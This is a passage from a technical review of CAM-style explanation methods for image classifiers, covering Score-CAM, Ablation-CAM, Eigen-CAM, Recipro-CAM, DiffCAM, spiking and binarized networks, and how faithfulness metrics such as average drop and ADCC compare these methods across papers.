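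Because RISE uses nothing from inside the network, it can also serve as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares RISE, using 4,000 masks, with explanation methods matched to each architecture. If such a method is no more faithful than RISE, its access to the network's internals has not helped.

### What each method needs

| Method | Classifier weights | Feature maps | Gradients | Extra forward passes |
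|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | yes | read | no | none |
| Grad-CAM | no | read | yes | none, but one backward pass |
| Score-CAM | no | read | no | one per channel, whole network |
| Ablation-CAM | no | read and change | no | one per channel, head only |
| Eigen-CAM | no | read | no | none |
| RISE | no | no | no | thousands, whole network |

Every method in the table except RISE, including the gradient-free CAM methods, multiplies feature maps by weights and so requires access to those maps. Wang and colleagues compute Score-CAM's weights from forward passes alone, but they mask the image with enlarged feature maps. Gradient-free CAM methods can therefore be used on an exported network that can't compute gradients, provided its feature maps are still readable, but not on a fully closed one.

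Score-CAM can run on an exported model with an extra output for its feature maps. Ablation-CAM also has to run the head on altered feature maps, which requires splitting the network or editing its graph. Eigen-CAM needs the least access of the CAM methods.

### Steps without a useful derivative

Full access doesn't help if the derivative itself is useless. Fasfous, Vemparala and colleagues (2021), in *BinaryCoP*, built a network that checks whether people are wearing face masks correctly. To run it on a cheap, low-power chip, they limited its weights and activations to −1 and 1 with the sign function:

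$$\mathrm{sign}(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sign function is flat on both sides of its jump, so its derivative is almost always zero. To train the network, Fasfous and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which treats the sign function as roughly the identity when passing the gradient backwards. The largest version of the network reached 98.1% accuracy on four classes, including "nose exposed" and "chin exposed".

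Grad-CAM was chosen over CAM because the network has no global average pooling, and it was applied to 5 × 5 feature maps in the middle of the network. In the largest version, at least four sign functions lie between those maps and the class scores. The true gradient through these functions is zero almost everywhere, so any usable channel weight must come from a substitute such as the straight-through estimator.

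#### Surrogate gradients

Spiking networks also lack a usable gradient. Each unit adds up its inputs over time in a value called the membrane potential, $u$, and emits a spike when $u$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) explain in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that the derivative of the spike with respect to $u$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not properly defined. A surrogate gradient replaces this derivative with a smooth or piecewise linear function during the backward pass, while the forward pass keeps the hard threshold.

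Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, use a triangle centred on the threshold:

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial u} = 0.3\,\max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \Big|\frac{u-\theta}{\theta}\Big|\Big)$$

where $o$ is 1 if the unit spikes and 0 if it doesn't. A small case shows what this does to an explanation. Let a channel with value $F$ set the potential of one unit with threshold 1, and let the class score be 2 if the unit spikes and 0 otherwise.

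| $F$ | Score | Surrogate gradient | Surrogate gradient × $F$ | Drop in score without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The surrogate gradient measures how close the unit is to its threshold, so the heatmap highlights the channel at 0.9, where it contributes nothing to the score, but not at 2.5, where the whole score depends on it. Closeness to the threshold is useful for training, because a small change in the weights could switch a nearby unit on or off, but it's a poor guide to what produced this score.

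A Grad-CAM map computed with surrogate gradients describes an altered computation that may not match any single smoothed version of the network. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (Gygax and Zenke, 2024) shows that an exact match is possible for a single unit. If the unit spikes at random, with a probability that rises smoothly with its potential, a matching surrogate equals the exact derivative of its expected output. In networks with several layers, however, surrogate gradients are generally not the gradient of any surrogate loss. This result concerns gradients for training the weights, but Grad-CAM's backward pass would combine the same mismatched parts, with slopes from smooth functions and activations from hard ones.

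Kim and Panda tried Grad-CAM with surrogate gradients on a spiking VGG11 that classified small photographs into 200 categories. At the fourth convolutional layer, the heatmaps were nearly uniform. They attribute this to approximation errors that build up from layer to layer. These errors may be only part of the reason, since Grad-CAM also does badly at middle layers of ordinary VGG networks.

The Spike Activation Map uses no gradients. Each time a unit spikes, each of its earlier spikes adds $\exp(-\gamma\,\Delta t)$ to its value, where $\Delta t$ is the time since that earlier spike. The map sums these values over all channels. With $\gamma = 0.5$, two spikes one and two steps ago add a total of 0.97, while two spikes eight and nine steps ago add only 0.03. The map therefore highlights places where units spike rapidly, regardless of which class the user asks about.

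There is only limited evidence that this map is better. Kim and Panda found that its values vary more across the image than those of the Grad-CAM map, but random noise would vary too. They also measured how closely the map resembles Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary VGG11, which is a different network and may use different image features.

#### Selecting boxes

An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes and discards all but the best. This selection has no useful derivative, but in an ordinary detector the score of the chosen box is still a differentiable function of the feature maps. *ODAM* (Zhao and Chan, 2023) uses this to explain detectors with gradients. It takes the gradient of one predicted attribute of one detected object, so two dogs in the same picture can have different maps. Each map explains the value of that attribute, but not why the detector kept the box and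 discarded its neighbours, which also depends on the other boxes' scores.

### Encoders without a class score

Some networks have no class score to differentiate. An encoder turns an image into a feature vector, and a program then assigns the image to the class whose reference images have the most similar vectors. This method can recognize categories absent from the training data, for which no classifier weights can exist.

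Liao, Gao and Zhang (2023), in *Feature Activation Map*, take the channel weights from the similarity instead. If $F_k$ are the pooled values of the image and $F'_k$ those of a reference image, their cosine similarity is

$$s = \sum_k \frac{F_k F'_k}{\|F\|\,\|F'\|}$$

Each channel contributes one term to this sum. Feature Activation Map divides each term by the size of the similarity, averages the results over several reference images of the same class, and scales them across channels so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. It then multiplies each feature map by its scaled contribution and adds up the products. If the encoder shortens the vector with a linear layer before the comparison, the method passes the weights back through that layer's matrix. The final map therefore explains the similarity between feature vectors, and it can change with a different set of reference images.

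Like LIFT-CAM, the method counts the size of a channel's activations twice. Suppose the pooled values are 2, 1 and 0 for the image and 1, 2 and 2 for the reference. The products are 2, 2 and 0, so the first two channels contribute equally to the similarity. After scaling, both have a weight of 1, but the first channel gets twice as much total heat as the second because its activations are twice as large. Using the reference values 1 and 2 as weights would give both channels the same total.

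Liao and colleagues tested the method on ten models, including some that had to recognize bird species they had never been trained on. Grad-CAM only needs a differentiable number to start from, and Zhu and colleagues had already applied it to the similarity of two images in 2019. Liao and colleagues' claim that all earlier CAM methods need a fully connected classifier is therefore too strong.

Feature Activation Map does not use gradients but still requires the encoder's feature maps. If an interface returns only the feature vector, RISE can still use the similarity between the masked image and a reference image as its score.

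## Channel weights computed without gradients

Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Recipro-CAM compute their heatmaps without gradients, so vanishing or noisy gradients cannot affect them. Each method, however, requires choices that Grad-CAM does not, such as what to put in the masked part of an image.

### Score-CAM

For a class $c$, the method of Wang and colleagues works as follows:

1. Run the network on the image $X$ and store the feature maps $A_k$.
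2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and apply min-max scaling, which gives a mask $H_k$ with values from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply the image by each mask and run the network on the result.
4. Subtract the output for a baseline image $X_b$:

$$C_k = f_c(X \odot H_k) - f_c(X_b)$$

5. Turn the values $C_k$ into channel weights, add up the weighted feature maps and apply a ReLU.

The paper contains two versions of step 5. Its definition uses $C_k$ itself as the weight, while its algorithm applies a softmax across the channels:

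$$\alpha_k = \frac{\exp(C_k)}{\sum_m \exp(C_m)}$$

Suppose two masked images score 5 and 4. In the first version, the weights depend heavily on the baseline. They are 5 and 4 if it scores 0, 2 and 1 if it scores 3, and 0.5 and −0.5 if it scores 4.5. In the second version, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 in all three cases, because the baseline shifts every $C_k$ by the same amount and cancels. These weights are always positive, so a channel that lowers the class score still adds heat, and the final ReLU removes nothing if the feature maps are non-negative.

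Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, describe a third version, which divides each output by the sum of all the outputs.

#### Class score or probability

The network may also apply an earlier softmax across the classes to turn its scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues recommend using probabilities because each masked image is run separately and the size of its raw scores is unpredictable. They demonstrate the difference on a photograph of a dog and a cat that the network classifies as a dog. When the target is "boxer", the map highlights the dog whether the weights come from class scores or from probabilities. When the target is "tiger cat", the map covers both animals with class scores but only the cat with probabilities. In a similar photograph, VGG-16 gave "bull mastiff" a probability of 49.6% and "tiger cat" only 0.2%, yet the map for each class highlighted the right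 animal.

The likely reason is the one that applied to Grad-CAM: the probability of "cat" also depends on the dog score. Suppose that one mask shows the dog, with a cat score of 6 and a dog score of 10, and another shows the cat, with a cat score of 7 and a dog score of 4. The weights for "cat", as shares of their total and with a baseline output of zero, are then:

| What becomes the weight | Mask showing the dog (%) | Mask showing the cat (%) |
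|---|---|---|
| Class score | 46 | 54 |
| Probability | 2 | 98 |
| Class score, then softmax across channels | 27 | 73 |
| Probability, then softmax across channels | 28 | 72 |

Using both softmaxes removes most of the contrast between channel weights. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so after the softmax across channels no weight can be more than $e$, or about 2.7, times any other. With 512 channels, the result may be close to a plain average of the feature maps. Using class scores instead of probabilities can cause the opposite problem. A gap of 10 between two scores becomes a factor of about 22,000 between their weights, so a single channel may determine nearly all of the heatmap. Results for Score-CAM are hard to compare without knowing which version of this step the software uses.

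#### Masks and masked images

Because of min-max scaling, a feature map that peaks at 0.04 gives the same mask as one with the same shape that peaks at 4, so a barely active channel uncovers as much of the photograph as a strong one. The final sum, however, uses the unscaled feature maps. If two regions raise the score equally when shown alone, but the channel marking the first peaks at 4 and the channel marking the second peaks at 0.04, the first region gets 100 times as much heat. The head may still rely on both equally, for instance by giving the weaker channel a larger weight. A channel with the same value everywhere has no mask, because the formula divides zero by zero. Eshghi and colleagues list sensitivity to mask design among the recurring problems of gradient-free methods, and their review includes ScoreCAM++, a variant that addresses the min-max scaling.

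The masked images also look unlike anything in the training data. Each contains a patch of the original photograph that fades into a uniform background, and the network's output may not reflect how it used that patch in the full scene. The background colour depends on when the mask is applied. Image classifiers usually subtract an average colour from every pixel before the first layer. Masking after that step fills the hidden area with the average colour, a brownish grey, while masking before it fills the area with black. A soft mask can also add evidence of its own, since its outline follows the shape of whatever activated the channel.

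Byun and Lee show a photograph of a spoonbill and some mallards that ResNet-50 classified as "pelican" with a probability of 23.5%. Recipro-CAM and Grad-CAM highlighted the spoonbill's beak, but Score-CAM's hottest area was the lake's surface. Byun and Lee treat this as an error, and it may be one, but a network could well use water as evidence for a pelican. We can't tell from the picture alone whether this one did.

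### Ablation-CAM

Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, leave the image alone and set one feature map at a time to zero. If $S_c^{(k)}$ is the class score without channel $k$, the channel weight is the relative drop:

$$w_k^c = \frac{S_c - S_c^{(k)}}{S_c}$$

The division by $S_c$ is the same for every channel, so it normally cancels when the software scales the heatmap. But if the class score is negative, as it often is for an unlikely class, the division reverses the sign of every weight. Suppose the score is −1 and removing a helpful channel lowers it to −3. The drop is 2, but the weight is 2/(−1) = −2. The ReLU then removes the evidence for the class and keeps the evidence against it. Dividing by the absolute value of the score, or not dividing at all, avoids this.

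#### Why removal doesn't reproduce CAM

Grad-CAM matches the original CAM on a GAP-linear head, and one might expect an exact measurement of each channel's effect to do so too. With such a head, however, removing channel $k$ removes the term $w_k^c F_k$ from the score, where $F_k$ is the channel's pooled value and $w_k^c$ now stands for the classifier weight. The drop is therefore

$$S_c - S_c^{(k)} = w_k^c F_k$$

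In the running example, the classifier weights are 2 and −1 and the pooled values are 1 and 0.5. The drops are 2 and −0.5, so their ratio is 4 to −1, whereas the ratio of CAM's weights is 2 to −1. The drops are accurate measurements, but they already include the size of the activations, so Ablation-CAM counts the activations twice when it multiplies the drops by the feature maps. LIFT-CAM also counts them twice.

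The distortion grows as the differences between channels increase. If one channel has a classifier weight of 1 and a pooled value of 5, and another has a weight of 5 and a pooled value of 1, each adds 5 to the score, but the first receives five times as much total heat as the second in Ablation-CAM's map.

Byun and Lee call Ablation-CAM's weight an "effective slope", but it divides the drop in the class score by the original score. A slope would divide the drop by the change in the channel, $F_k$. Dividing by $F_k$ recovers the classifier weight exactly on a GAP-linear head. On a head that is nonlinear after the pooling, it gives the average slope between zero and the channel's current value, which also works for a channel that is saturated on its own. It doesn't work for two redundant channels, because removing either one alone has little effect on the score.

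The choice between class score and probability matters more here than for Grad-CAM. When the prediction is confident, the gradient of the probability shrinks by the same factor in every channel, but the drop in probability from removing a channel shrinks by a different factor for each one. If two classes' scores differ by 7, and two channels add 2 and 4 to the winning score, removing each channel separately lowers the winning probability by about 0.006 and 0.047. The second channel then looks eight times as important as the first, although it contributes only twice as much to the score.

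### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM looks for the pattern that the feature maps have most in common. *CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* (2024) describes the calculation. The method flattens each feature map into a column of numbers and puts the columns side by side in a matrix $B$, with one row per position and one column per channel. The singular value decomposition of $B$, with the strongest pattern first, gives the heatmap $H$:

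$$B = \sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^{\top}, \qquad H = Bv_1 = \sigma_1 u_1$$

The vector $v_1$ supplies the channel weights, and $u_1$, reshaped into a grid, is the heatmap. The formula doesn't depend on the class. In the running example, the first feature map has a 4 in the top left cell and the second has a 2 in the bottom right cell. The strongest pattern is the first map by itself, so the weights are 1 and 0 and the heatmap is nonzero only in the top left cell. This happens to suit the class with weights 2 and −1, but a class with weights −1 and 3 would get the same heatmap, even though the top left cell lowers that class's score.

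A small change in activation can also shift the heatmap abruptly. In this example, if the activation in the second map rose from 3.9 to 4.1, the strongest pattern would switch to the second channel and all the heat would move to the opposite corner. Real feature maps overlap, so a complete switch should be rare, but the heatmap can still be unstable whenever the two strongest patterns are about equally strong.

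Eigen-CAM heatmaps often look convincing because the main pattern in a photograph of one large object is usually the object. Gildenblat and contributors (2021), in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, a widely used collection of CAM software, note that Eigen-CAM has no class discrimination "but seems to give great results". A convincing heatmap can't show what the classifier used, and Eigen-CAM put more heat than any other method on the region that the masked VGG-16 could not use. The collection also offers a version that multiplies the feature maps by their gradients before finding the main pattern, which makes the heatmap depend on the class but requires gradients.

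The sign of the pattern is arbitrary, since negating both $u_1$ and $v_1$ leaves their product unchanged. If the software returns the negative version, a ReLU sets the whole map to zero. Seg-Eigen-CAM, another method in the same collection, corrects the sign for this reason.

*CNN Explainability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* also objects that the first pattern may account for only a small part of the variation, and that flattening discards the arrangement of the cells. Shuffling the positions would indeed leave Eigen-CAM's weights unchanged, though the same is true of the classifier weights in CAM. Its proposed replacement uses a Tucker decomposition, which keeps rows, columns and channels as separate dimensions. An extended version combines all the patterns instead of using only the strongest.

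### Recipro-CAM

Byun and Lee mask the feature maps by position. For each cell $n$ of the grid, a mask $M^n$ keeps the values of all channels in that cell and sets everything else to zero. The head $g$ then runs on the masked feature maps, and the probability of the target class becomes the heat for that cell:

$$y_c^n = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(A \odot M^n)\big)_c$$

Min-max scaling these values produces the final heatmap. The method has no channel weights, so it avoids the problem of using one number for a whole feature map.

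On a GAP-linear head, keeping only cell $(i,j)$ gives a class score of $M_c(i,j)/Z + b_c$, where $M_c$ is the original class activation map. If Recipro-CAM used class scores, its heatmap after min-max scaling would therefore be identical to CAM's. The softmax changes this slightly. A class score of 15, spread over the 49 cells of a ResNet, amounts to about 0.3 per cell, and for such small scores $s_c$ and $N$ classes

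$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_c \approx \frac{1}{N}\big(1 + s_c - \bar{s}\big)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score over all classes. Recipro-CAM then approximates the target's class activation map minus the average of all the classes' maps. This fits Byun and Lee's pictures for ResNet-50, several of which closely resemble those from Grad-CAM. It also means that Recipro-CAM adds little on a standard ResNet, where reading the classifier weights would give nearly the same heatmap.

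The method is more useful for a head like VGG-16's, but there it can miss evidence that depends on a combination of patterns. In the earlier example, the hidden unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$ gave a score of 1 with both patterns present, but keeping either cell alone gives 0. Every cell therefore scores 0, and min-max scaling divides zero by zero. Byun and Lee also tried a soft mask of 3 × 3 cells, which lets neighbouring patterns contribute jointly to the score. With ResNet-50, it scored 80.97 on a combined quality measure, compared with 80.84 for single cells. However, a ResNet is a poor test of whether the larger mask captures combinations, because its head is linear.

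Min-max scaling also makes cells that contribute nothing appear bright, as it does in a CAM without a ReLU. In the running example, the two empty cells appear at a fifth of full brightness.

### The four methods on a GAP-linear head

The table shows each method's result for the running example before the ReLU and any min-max scaling, with the top left cell set to 1. The Score-CAM result assumes that each cell depends only on its own patch of the image and that a hidden patch produces no activation.

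| Method | Channel weights | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2 and −1 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Recipro-CAM, using class scores | none | 1 | −0.25 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.33 and −0.33 | 1 | −0.13 |
| Score-CAM, using class scores and softmax across channels | 0.92 and 0.08 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |

The cell that lowers the class score has a positive value under Score-CAM and none under Eigen-CAM. A ReLU would hide most of these differences here, but in a real network several channels overlap in each cell, and the errors affect what remains after the ReLU.

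### What the extra runs cost

| Method | Extra runs, VGG-16 | Extra runs, ResNet-50 | Part that runs again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM | 512 | 2,048 | whole network |
| Ablation-CAM | 512 | 2,048 | head |
| Recipro-CAM | 196 | 49 | head |
| Eigen-CAM | 0 | 0 | none |

These counts are for the last convolutional layer and exclude the initial run on the unaltered image. Score-CAM may need one more run for its baseline. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels as VGG-16, but each run of VGG-16 takes nearly four times as many multiplications, so Score-CAM takes about 8 trillion multiplications on either network.

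Byun and Lee timed several methods on 1,000 images with a desktop graphics card. *TorchCAM* (Fernandez, 2020), another collection of CAM software, gives laptop times that exclude the initial run.

| Method | ResNet-50, desktop GPU (ms) | ResNet-18, laptop GPU (ms) | ResNet-18, laptop CPU (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | – | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Recipro-CAM | 13.8 | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 16.0 | 3.7 | 40.7 |
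| Score-CAM | 2,039.7 | 304.7 | 6,796.9 |

Score-CAM's two seconds on ResNet-50 work out at about one millisecond per masked image. Two seconds is tolerable for a single photograph, but 50,000 validation images would take 28 hours. Score-CAM took 82 times as long as Grad-CAM on the laptop's graphics chip and 167 times as long on its processor. Running time depends on the size of the network as well as the number of runs. Fernandez measured only 35 milliseconds for Score-CAM on MobileNetV3-Large with the laptop's graphics chip, though the software may have chosen a layer with fewer channels.

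Ablation-CAM should take much less compute than Score-CAM because it doesn't have to rerun the convolutional layers. With a GAP-linear head, it can take even less. Every drop in the class score equals $w_k^c F_k$, so 2,048 multiplications replace the 2,048 extra runs of the head.

#### Fewer runs

The simplest way to reduce computation is to skip channels that are zero everywhere, since they add nothing to the heatmap whatever their weight. Gildenblat and contributors' software runs many masked inputs in one batch for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM, which saves time but does not reduce computation.

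Testing several channels together reduces computation more. *Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) removes groups of feature maps instead of single ones. Cluster-CAM, which Eshghi and colleagues also cover, uses a clustering algorithm to group the feature maps, so it needs fewer forward passes. With 2,048 channels in 32 groups, a method that tests each group once needs 32 forward passes. Thota, Nagaraju and Korra designed LowRank-CAM for medical images. It uses a singular value decomposition to extract a few dominant spatial patterns, which replace the individual feature maps that Score-CAM would have to test.

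If all the channels in a group share one weight, the result depends on what they have in common. Grouping the two channels of the running example would give a joint drop of 1.5, and the channel that counts against the class would get the same positive weight as the one that counts for it. Grouping can also help, because removing two redundant channels together reveals an effect that removing either one alone would miss. A good grouping would therefore combine channels that have the same effect on the class. Channels with similar feature maps don't necessarily have the same effect, since the head can give opposite weights to two channels that respond in the same place.

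### DiffCAM

DiffCAM runs no tests on the network's output. Li and colleagues take the channel weights from a comparison between the image and a group of reference images. Let $z$ be the list of the image's pooled values and $\hat\mu$ the average of the same lists for the reference group. They look for the weights $w$ that separate the image from the group as far as possible, relative to the variation within the group:

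$$J(w) = \frac{\big(w^{\top}(z - \hat\mu)\big)^2}{w^{\top}S_v\,w}, \qquad w^{*} = S_v^{-1}(z - \hat\mu)$$

The matrix $S_v$ records how much the reference images vary in each channel and how the channels vary together. If the channels vary independently, each channel's weight is the image's difference from the reference average divided by the reference images' variation in that channel. A difference of 2 gives a weight of 2 where the variation is 1, and a weight of 0.5 where it is 4. The heatmap is the usual weighted sum of the feature maps.

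The reference group determines what the map explains. Comparing an image with images from all other classes shows what distinguishes it from the rest. Comparing it with images from a single other class shows why it doesn't belong to that class. For example, when a handwritten 9 was compared with zeros, the map highlighted the bottom of the digit. Li and colleagues also compared misclassified zeros, most of which the network had labeled as sixes, with ordinary zeros. The maps highlighted broken loops and stray strokes, which may have caused the errors.

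DiffCAM's formula contains no class score, so it also works on encoders without a classifier, but it can't show which features a classifier used. If an image is unusual in some channel, that channel gets a large weight even when its classifier weight is zero. Li and colleagues report that the maps change, as they should, when they randomize the network's weights. But randomizing only the final classifier, while keeping the same reference group, would not change the map.

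Li and colleagues argue for their approach with the example of a student who fails a language test. Writing is the harder part, so the classifier relies mostly on the writing score. This student reads badly but writes as well as the average student who passed, yet a gradient would attribute the failure to writing. The example shows that a gradient can be a bad explanation of one case, but it doesn't require giving up the classifier. Multiplying each classifier weight by the difference between the student's score and the average score of those who passed would give writing a value of zero and identify reading as the cause.

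The example also shows a limitation of heatmaps. The student fails because something is missing. When a feature is missing from an image, its pooled value is below the reference average and, if the channels vary independently, its weight is negative. But its feature map is close to zero everywhere, so the product of the weight and the map is also close to zero, and the absence doesn't appear in the heatmap.

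With many channels, the reference group is also too small to estimate $S_v$ properly. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues used the 100 most similar class averages. One hundred points can vary in at most 99 independent directions, while ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so they had to add a small constant $\lambda$ to the matrix's diagonal to make it invertible. In the 1,949 or more directions without variation, the inverse multiplies $z - \hat\mu$ by the large factor $1/\lambda$. The weights then come mainly from the part of $z - \hat\mu$ in those directions, and the measured variation has little effect beyond excluding the directions that do vary.

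DiffCAM avoids gradients but keeps part of CAM's architectural constraint. Li and colleagues state that it assumes a linear classifier on the final features, and it compares features averaged over the whole feature map. A head that treats positions differently, as VGG-16's does, can give different class scores to two images with identical averages. If DiffCAM compared one of these images with the other, $z - \hat\mu$ would be zero and the map would be blank.

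## Whether gradient-free maps are more faithful

Score-CAM's maps usually get better faithfulness scores than Grad-CAM's, but the margin ranges from 1 to 40 percentage points. On one common measure, a map that highlights the whole image also gets a nearly perfect score. The scores therefore mean little unless the reader knows what raises a score on each measure.

### What the measures reward

Average drop measures how much confidence the network loses when it sees only the highlighted part of an image. Let $Y_i$ be the probability of the target class for image $i$, and $O_i$ the probability after multiplying each pixel by its heatmap value. For $N$ images,

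$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\ Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}$$

Increase in confidence, or average increase, is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is higher than $Y_i$. If the scores for three images go from 0.8 to 0.6, from 0.5 to 0.5 and from 0.4 to 0.6, the average drop is 8.3% and the average increase is 33%. A map tends to score better on both measures when it leaves enough of the image visible to recognize the object. Average drop measures relative change, so a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as one from 0.9 to 0.45, while average increase counts every rise equally, however small.

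Average drop in deletion does the opposite. It multiplies the image by one minus the heatmap, so a large drop is good.

Deletion removes pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and tracks the class probability, and insertion adds them in the same order. Each is scored by the area under the probability curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion. Only the order of the pixels matters, so making a map brighter overall doesn't improve its score. A map does well on deletion when it ranks some small, indispensable detail first, and on insertion when its top-ranked pixels alone are enough for the network to recognize the class.

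Overlap with an object's outline rewards covering the object, whether or not the network used it.

### Score-CAM against Grad-CAM

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM with VGG-16 on 2,000 random ImageNet images. They muted half of the pixels in each image so that a method couldn't score well by highlighting everything. Score-CAM had an average drop of 31.5% and an average increase of 30.6%, compared with 47.8% and 19.6% for Grad-CAM. RISE, which also uses no gradients, had an average drop of 47.0% and an average increase of 14.0%, so avoiding gradients was not enough to do well.

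The average drop test also resembles the way Score-CAM chooses its weights. Both run the network on a masked image and count a high class probability as success. Some of Score-CAM's advantage on this test therefore comes from the similarity.

Other researchers have repeated the comparison. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, while Jung and Oh used samples of 1,000 to evaluate LIFT-CAM. Two papers on newer methods also give figures for both. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 images, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Sahar, Madni and colleagues, 2026) used 500.

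| Network | Test by | Average drop (%), Grad-CAM | Average drop (%), Score-CAM | Average increase (%), Grad-CAM | Average increase (%), Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Wang and colleagues | 47.8 | 31.5 | 19.6 | 30.6 |
| VGG-16 | Poppi and colleagues | 66.4 | 26.1 | 5.9 | 24.8 |
| VGG-16 | Jung and Oh | 32.1 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.4 |
| VGG-16 | Dekdegue and colleagues | 16.9 | 16.0 | 37.2 | 39.9 |
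| ResNet-50 | Poppi and colleagues | 33.0 | 8.6 | 24.3 | 46.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Jung and Oh | 15.8 | 14.8 | 39.0 | 37.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Dekdegue and colleagues | 26.3 | 20.1 | 30.2 | 32.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Sahar and colleagues | 54.1 | 48.9 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

Score-CAM has a lower average drop than Grad-CAM in all eight rows and a higher average increase in six. But Grad-CAM's average drop on ResNet-50 ranges from 15.8% to 54.1%, so the test procedure affects the results more than the choice between the two methods does.

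The choice of images explains only a little of this. Jung and Oh tested what is evidently VGG-16 on ten samples of 1,000 images, and Grad-CAM's average drop ranged from 29.2% to 34.4%. Score-CAM beat it in all ten samples. Rankings within one paper are therefore fairly stable, but sampling can't explain the gap between Jung and Oh's 32.1% and the 66.4% that Poppi and colleagues report.

Score-CAM led by 16 points in Wang and colleagues' test but by 1 point in Jung and Oh's test on ResNet-50. The choice of network does not explain this difference, because Score-CAM's lead was still less than 4 points when Jung and Oh tested it on VGG-16.

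In Jung and Oh's ResNet-50 results, XGrad-CAM, a gradient-based method, did better than both Score-CAM and Grad-CAM, with an average drop of 13.4%. This is puzzling because XGrad-CAM should produce the same map as Grad-CAM on a GAP-linear head, which is why Poppi and colleagues left it out of their ResNet tests. Jung and Oh treat ResNet-50's head as linear, so the two methods should have tied. Perhaps the feature maps came from the last convolution itself, before the normalization and ReLU, where the two methods do differ. Whatever the cause, the 2.4-point gap between them is larger than the 1-point gap between Score-CAM and Grad-CAM.

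#### The effect of the chosen layer

Cai measured how much the choice of layer affects average drop. In ResNet-50, moving from the layer just before pooling to the last convolution raised it from 13.8% to 16.9% for Grad-CAM and from 13.8% to 40.0% for XGrad-CAM. In VGG-16, a similar move raised it from 22.4% to 67.3% for Grad-CAM++ and from 25.1% to 73.3% for HiResCAM.

A ReLU between the two layers can't explain the jump for HiResCAM. Wherever the ReLU sets a cell to zero, the derivative before it is also zero, so the map would be the same on both sides. VGG-16's max pooling is a more likely cause if the later layer comes after it, because many derivatives before the pooling are zero, which breaks HiResCAM's heat into isolated cells.

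Papers also differ in which class they explain. Dekdegue and colleagues use the true class, while Cai uses the predicted one, as do Sahar and colleagues. When the network is wrong, the true class may have a tiny probability, so even a very small change in it can produce a large relative drop. The target also affects the average drop, which was much lower for Grad-CAM with ReST.

#### Keeping the region or removing it

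Score-CAM's advantage is less consistent when a test removes the highlighted region instead of keeping it. On ResNet-50, Poppi and colleagues found that Score-CAM had a better (lower) deletion score than Grad-CAM, 13.3% compared with 17.5%. Dekdegue and colleagues found the reverse, with 21.1% for Score-CAM and 18.2% for Grad-CAM, as did Sahar and colleagues, with 11.6% and 9.3%. In Jung and Oh's ten VGG-16 samples, covering the region Score-CAM highlighted lowered confidence by 24.8% on average, compared with 30.8% for Grad-CAM's region.

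This pattern fits the way Score-CAM works. It selects feature maps by how well the network does when given only the region they mark, which is different from how much worse it does without that region. If a picture contains two ducks, either one may be enough for the network to predict "duck", so removing one may have little effect.

### A map of almost everything

Poppi and colleagues exposed the weakness of average drop with a deliberately useless method called Fake-CAM. Its map is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, where it is 0. Multiplying an image by this map barely changes the image, so the network's confidence hardly falls.

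They proposed a combined measure, Average DCC (ADCC), to prevent this. Coherency is the correlation between a map and the map that the same method produces after masking the image with the first one, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the total heat in the map as a share of the maximum. The combined measure is the harmonic mean

$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \dfrac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}}$$

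ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is low if any one of its parts is low. One of those parts is 1 minus complexity. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0. The table gives percentages.

| Method | VGG-16: average drop | VGG-16: complexity | VGG-16: ADCC | ResNet-50: average drop | ResNet-50: complexity | ResNet-50: ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
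| Grad-CAM | 66.4 | 15.7 | 53.5 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 75.3 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.9 | 26.3 | 75.7 | 12.8 | 44.0 | 75.9 |
| Score-CAM | 26.1 | 20.3 | 81.7 | 8.6 | 42.1 | 78.1 |

On ResNet-50, Score-CAM's maps contain nearly twice as much heat as Grad-CAM's. Score-CAM leads by 24 points on average drop but by only 3 points on ADCC. Grad-CAM has the higher ADCC on the two ResNeXt networks, which are variants of ResNet (76.1% against 75.4%, and 77.6% against 75.6%).

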